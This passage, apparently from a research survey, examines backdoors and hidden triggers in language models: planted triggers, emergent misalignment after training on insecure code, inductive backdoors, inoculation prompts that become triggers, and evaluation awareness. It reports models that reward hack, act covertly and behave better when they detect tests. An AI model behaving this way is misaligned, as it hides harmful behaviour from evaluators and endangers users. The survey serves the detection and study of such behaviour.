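A backdoor doesn't always respond to near misses of its trigger, however. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), researchers used a small set of add-on weights to plant a backdoor triggered by a citation of a numbered section of an internet standard. They expected the model to respond to any technical authority with a section number, because a general rule seemed easier to store than an exact sequence of eight tokens. They tried 42 prefixes of ten kinds and found that the backdoor generalised less than that. Bullwinkel's team acknowledges that an attacker could also make a trigger more exact by training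 the model to ignore near misses.

A backdoor that also responds to inputs other than its planted trigger is easier to activate, but the planted trigger can be harder to identify. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models from six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the evaluator knew the attacker's goal, such as making the model stop refusing harmful requests, and tried about 12,000 tokens from the vocabulary one at a time. In most models the planted token worked very well, but so did many others, and in one model the planted trigger ranked only in the middle.

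A standard program that searches for prompts to get past a model's refusals found many that worked, but never the planted trigger. A version that also tracked the model's internal direction for refusal did no better. A third method, which measures how much a token changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

Evaluators may not need the real trigger to decide that a model is unsafe, if they find another string that sets off the same behaviour. But clean models also have prompts that defeat their refusals, so finding one is weak evidence of tampering.

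Hughes and colleagues go further and claim that defending against a good backdoor is impossible unless the defender knows the attacker's objective. Their example is that the words "Respond Spanish:" make any model switch to Spanish, which nobody would call malicious. This shows that finding a trigger is not enough to prove that a model has a malicious backdoor. But searching for triggers can still be useful, since the Microsoft scanner produced working ones without using the objective, which was needed only to judge them.

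### A planted gate with more behind it than anyone planted

In all these experiments the researchers chose both the trigger and the behaviour. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues got a behaviour they had not chosen. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant returned insecure code without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, which the team called emergent misalignment. When Owain Evans, one of the team, appeared on the same podcast, AXRP (2025), its host, Daniel Filan, said such answers made up 6% of responses to a set of questions fixed in advance and 20% on questions the team had selected because the problem showed up there. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

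The team also trained a version on insecure code when a trigger was in the prompt and on secure code otherwise. This model showed no misalignment without the trigger, but with it was somewhat more misaligned than the model trained without a trigger. The team planted the trigger, but the training data contained only code, so the broad change in values that the trigger activated came from the model's own generalisation. An evaluator who found the trigger and inspected only the code would have underestimated the trigger's effect.

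Evans also warned Filan that if a developer mixed the bad data with a lot of good data on other subjects, there would be "an implicit backdoor", because the training would reward bad behaviour only on data of one particular form. Tests in ordinary language could miss a model that misbehaves only when coding.

Late in 2025 Betley, Evans and others published a paper on what they call inductive backdoors, in which a model learns both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising from its training data. They trained a model on goals that match those of the good Terminator in the later films. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the goals of that film's murderous Terminator.

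Neither the bad goals nor that year appeared in the training data, so a developer who searched the data for suspicious examples would find nothing to remove. A scanner that relies on memorised strings would presumably fail too, because the model was never trained on the trigger. However, someone who knew the films and saw the pattern in the data could guess the trigger and test it in a minute.

The same paper contains a second example, which later researchers have reused. The training data combined 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 harmless answers that match Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The prompts for those 90 all included an instruction to use an unusual format. The trained model often took on Hitler's whole persona when given that instruction, and behaved normally otherwise.

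### Gates that nobody designed

Ten months after Evans's warning about mixed data, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) reported a test of it in *Conditional misalignment*. They deliberately included misaligned examples in the training data but did not train any gate. The gates were by-products of three measures that developers use to prevent emergent misalignment.

The simplest measure is to mix good data in with the bad. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 80% were ordinary and 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked what to do if bored on a road trip. When the question was about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, including some unrelated to cooking. The model scored as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness.

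The researchers got a stronger effect by mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in the training data. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions, which were about wishes, boredom and making money, less than 0.4% of the time. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to fill in a template formatted as Python code. With 20% insecure code in the data, the rate of misaligned answers was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for its successor, GPT-4.1.

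Another measure is to train on good data afterwards, which is roughly what safety training does. The researchers took GPT-4o models that had learned from insecure code and trained them on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. Misalignment almost vanished on the standard questions, but with the coding template it was still 0.41%, about ten times the rate without it. An evaluator who knew about the template would need around 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer, while one who didn't use it would need several thousand.

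The last measure is inoculation prompting. During training, the developer adds an instruction that explains the bad behaviour, such as telling the model that it is a malicious assistant. The developer hopes that the model will link the behaviour to the instruction and behave well without it. Anthropic has begun using the technique to train Claude. In most of the experiments, inoculated models behaved well on the standard questions, but the instruction became a trigger for the bad behaviour, as did sentences that the researchers had no reason to suspect.

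Researchers tried inoculation with the Hitler data by adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" throughout training. Without a system prompt, nine of the ten models lost the persona completely or almost completely. With the instruction restored, almost every answer to a question about the model's name contained "Hitler", compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. "When roleplaying, be funny!" also triggered the persona, as did "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the training instruction.

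Results varied greatly between models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. When told to be funny, some never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. An evaluator therefore can't test one model and assume that a retrained version has the same triggers.

Changes to the training made these triggers weaker, and sometimes narrower. GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers gave misaligned responses to 11.6% of questions when the exact inoculation prompt was present, compared with 21.6% when it was trained on another model's answers. The version trained on its own answers gave none under a harmless variant of the prompt or one with the opposite meaning. This is better for users, but an evaluator who tried only those variants would have found no misaligned responses.

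Later evidence on how common these backdoors are is mixed. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) searched for them with nine categories of prompt. Prompts that shared the inoculation prompt's structure or keywords triggered a backdoor in one experiment, but there was no clear new one in another. The paper recommends subtracting the effect each prompt already had on the model before fine-tuning, much as evaluators can use a predecessor model as a baseline.

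Dubiński and colleagues used small-scale supervised fine-tuning in their experiments. A November 2025 Anthropic study by Monte MacDiarmid and others comes closer to how developers train a released model. Its models had learned reward hacking, which means collecting the reward for a task without really doing it, and they became misaligned more broadly. The team then gave them safety training on prompts that resembled ordinary chat. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic tasks, where the model works through many steps with tools.

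This is the clearest case so far of a gated value change that emerged from realistic training. It counts as drift because nobody chose agentic work as the trigger. The changed values appear in situations the safety training did not cover. The trigger is also very broad, since agentic work is a whole category of use, and the team found it by running a second kind of evaluation. A developer who tested only in chat would have released the model without finding the problem.

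In most of these cases, the people who found the behaviour had an advantage that an ordinary evaluator lacks. Dubiński and colleagues, for example, knew what the bad training data looked like and wrote prompts to resemble it. They doubt that anyone without this knowledge would guess the cues. A developer has the model's training data, but somebody would still have to recognise which of its many parts had taught the model something bad.

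### Noticing a test

The gates above depend on what the prompt contains. A model's behaviour may also depend on whether it identifies the situation as a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported on an attempt to train reasoning models not to act covertly, for instance by hiding relevant information. The training made covert actions much rarer but did not eliminate them. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation looked like a test. The researchers also found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them. They could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

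The measured effect was a change in rates, so this condition controls the behaviour less strictly than a trigger string would. But it is an especially bad condition for testing, because the behaviour changes when the situation seems real to the model. The year in the sleeper agents' prompts was a crude version of this condition, with 2023 standing for training and 2024 for use. An evaluator could meet that condition by typing 2024, but meeting this one takes a convincing staged scenario and some way to tell whether the model believed it was real.

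In this study, the clue came from the model's written reasoning. A model that reached the same conclusion without writing it down would give the same answers but leave evaluators with less evidence. Training that happened to discourage such remarks would therefore remove that evidence and might leave the awareness in place. Probes on activations could help, though planting the backdoors may have amplified the signal that the sleeper-agent probes detected, making it easier to find.

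Hughes and colleagues also criticise the backdoor literature for mostly assuming that an attacker installs one specific phrase that triggers one specific behaviour. They argue that this takes too little account of how quickly models have become better at working out their situation.

### The gates side by side

The table compares these gates with the two kinds of lock whose hardness depends on cryptographic assumptions. In the column on internal traces, "answers only" means that the finding described above came from the model's answers, not its internals.

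| Gate | Origin | Width | Meaning to a human reader | Cost of finding it | Internal traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The year 2024 in a coding request | Planted | Every coding request with that year | Plain | A few guesses and a check of the code | Strong; two short texts were enough to build a probe |
| The word DEPLOYMENT between bars | Planted | Often wider than the string | Some | 510 samples and a search, which failed on 5 of 41 models | Yes, in attention and in how predictable the output was |
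| Obsession with a fictional franchise | Planted | Many phrasings | Plain | High; 1 of 512 samples was related | Faint; the nearest sample ranked among noise |
| The year 1984, after harmless training data | Generalised from the data | One year | Plain to someone who knows the films | One good guess; searching the data would not help | Answers only |
| A coding template, after mixed data | Emergent | Any question in that format | Only with knowledge of the data | Low for someone who knows the data | Answers only |
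| Sentences like the inoculation prompt | Emergent | Similar and opposite sentences, varying between copies | Partial | A list of prompts for each copy | Answers only |
| Agentic tasks, after safety training in chat | Emergent | A whole category of use | Plain | A second kind of evaluation | Answers only |
| A situation that seems real | Emergent | Potentially most real use | Plain | Scenes that the model accepts as real | Written reasoning, while the model writes it |
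| A signature check | Theoretical | A negligible share of inputs | None | Beyond any efficient black-box tester | Visible in the weights |
| An obfuscated check | Theoretical | A negligible share of inputs | None | Beyond any efficient tester, even with the weights | None that an efficient reader can find |

Nearly all the gates from real models are wide or meaningful to a person, while the theoretical ones are neither. This does not show that training produces only wide or meaningful gates, because the upper part of the table includes a gate only if somebody planted it, and so knew its condition, or opened it. An emergent gate that nobody has opened would be missing from it.

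Suppose training leaves a model with ten triggered behaviours, and evaluators can elicit eight of them by copying the style of the training data. They publish those eight, all of which are easy to trigger. They would publish the same eight if the model had 200 more that they couldn't elicit instead of two, so the table of findings can't show how many they missed. This is a selection effect, a bias that comes from how cases get into a sample.

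Standard test questions are known to have missed one trigger. In their original paper on emergent misalignment, Betley's team included a control in which the user explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Models trained on this data seemed well behaved, and the team concluded that the stated purpose had prevented the problem. In 2026, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same data and again found almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they framed the questions as material for a class, an average of 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, though the figure for GPT-4o was only about 0.3%.

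The planted gates are also biased towards triggers that are convenient to plant. Researchers mostly install them with a short round of fine-tuning, which may leave unusually clear traces. Hughes and colleagues found that their planted backdoors also disturbed other behaviour, with changes in scores on one truthfulness test ranging from −7.5 to +10 points. They argue that nobody would release a model damaged like this. If so, a success rate like 36 out of 41 may overstate how well the same scanner would do against a careful attacker.

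A failed search is good evidence that a model has no trigger only if the search would probably have found one. The Microsoft scanner has a measured success rate on fixed phrases, so its failure to find any is some evidence that the model has no memorised phrase leading to one of the two behaviours the scanner measures. An efficient black-box search has practically no chance of finding a cryptographic lock, so its failure is almost no evidence that a model lacks one. The reason to doubt that ordinary training builds such locks is still the argument about gradients.
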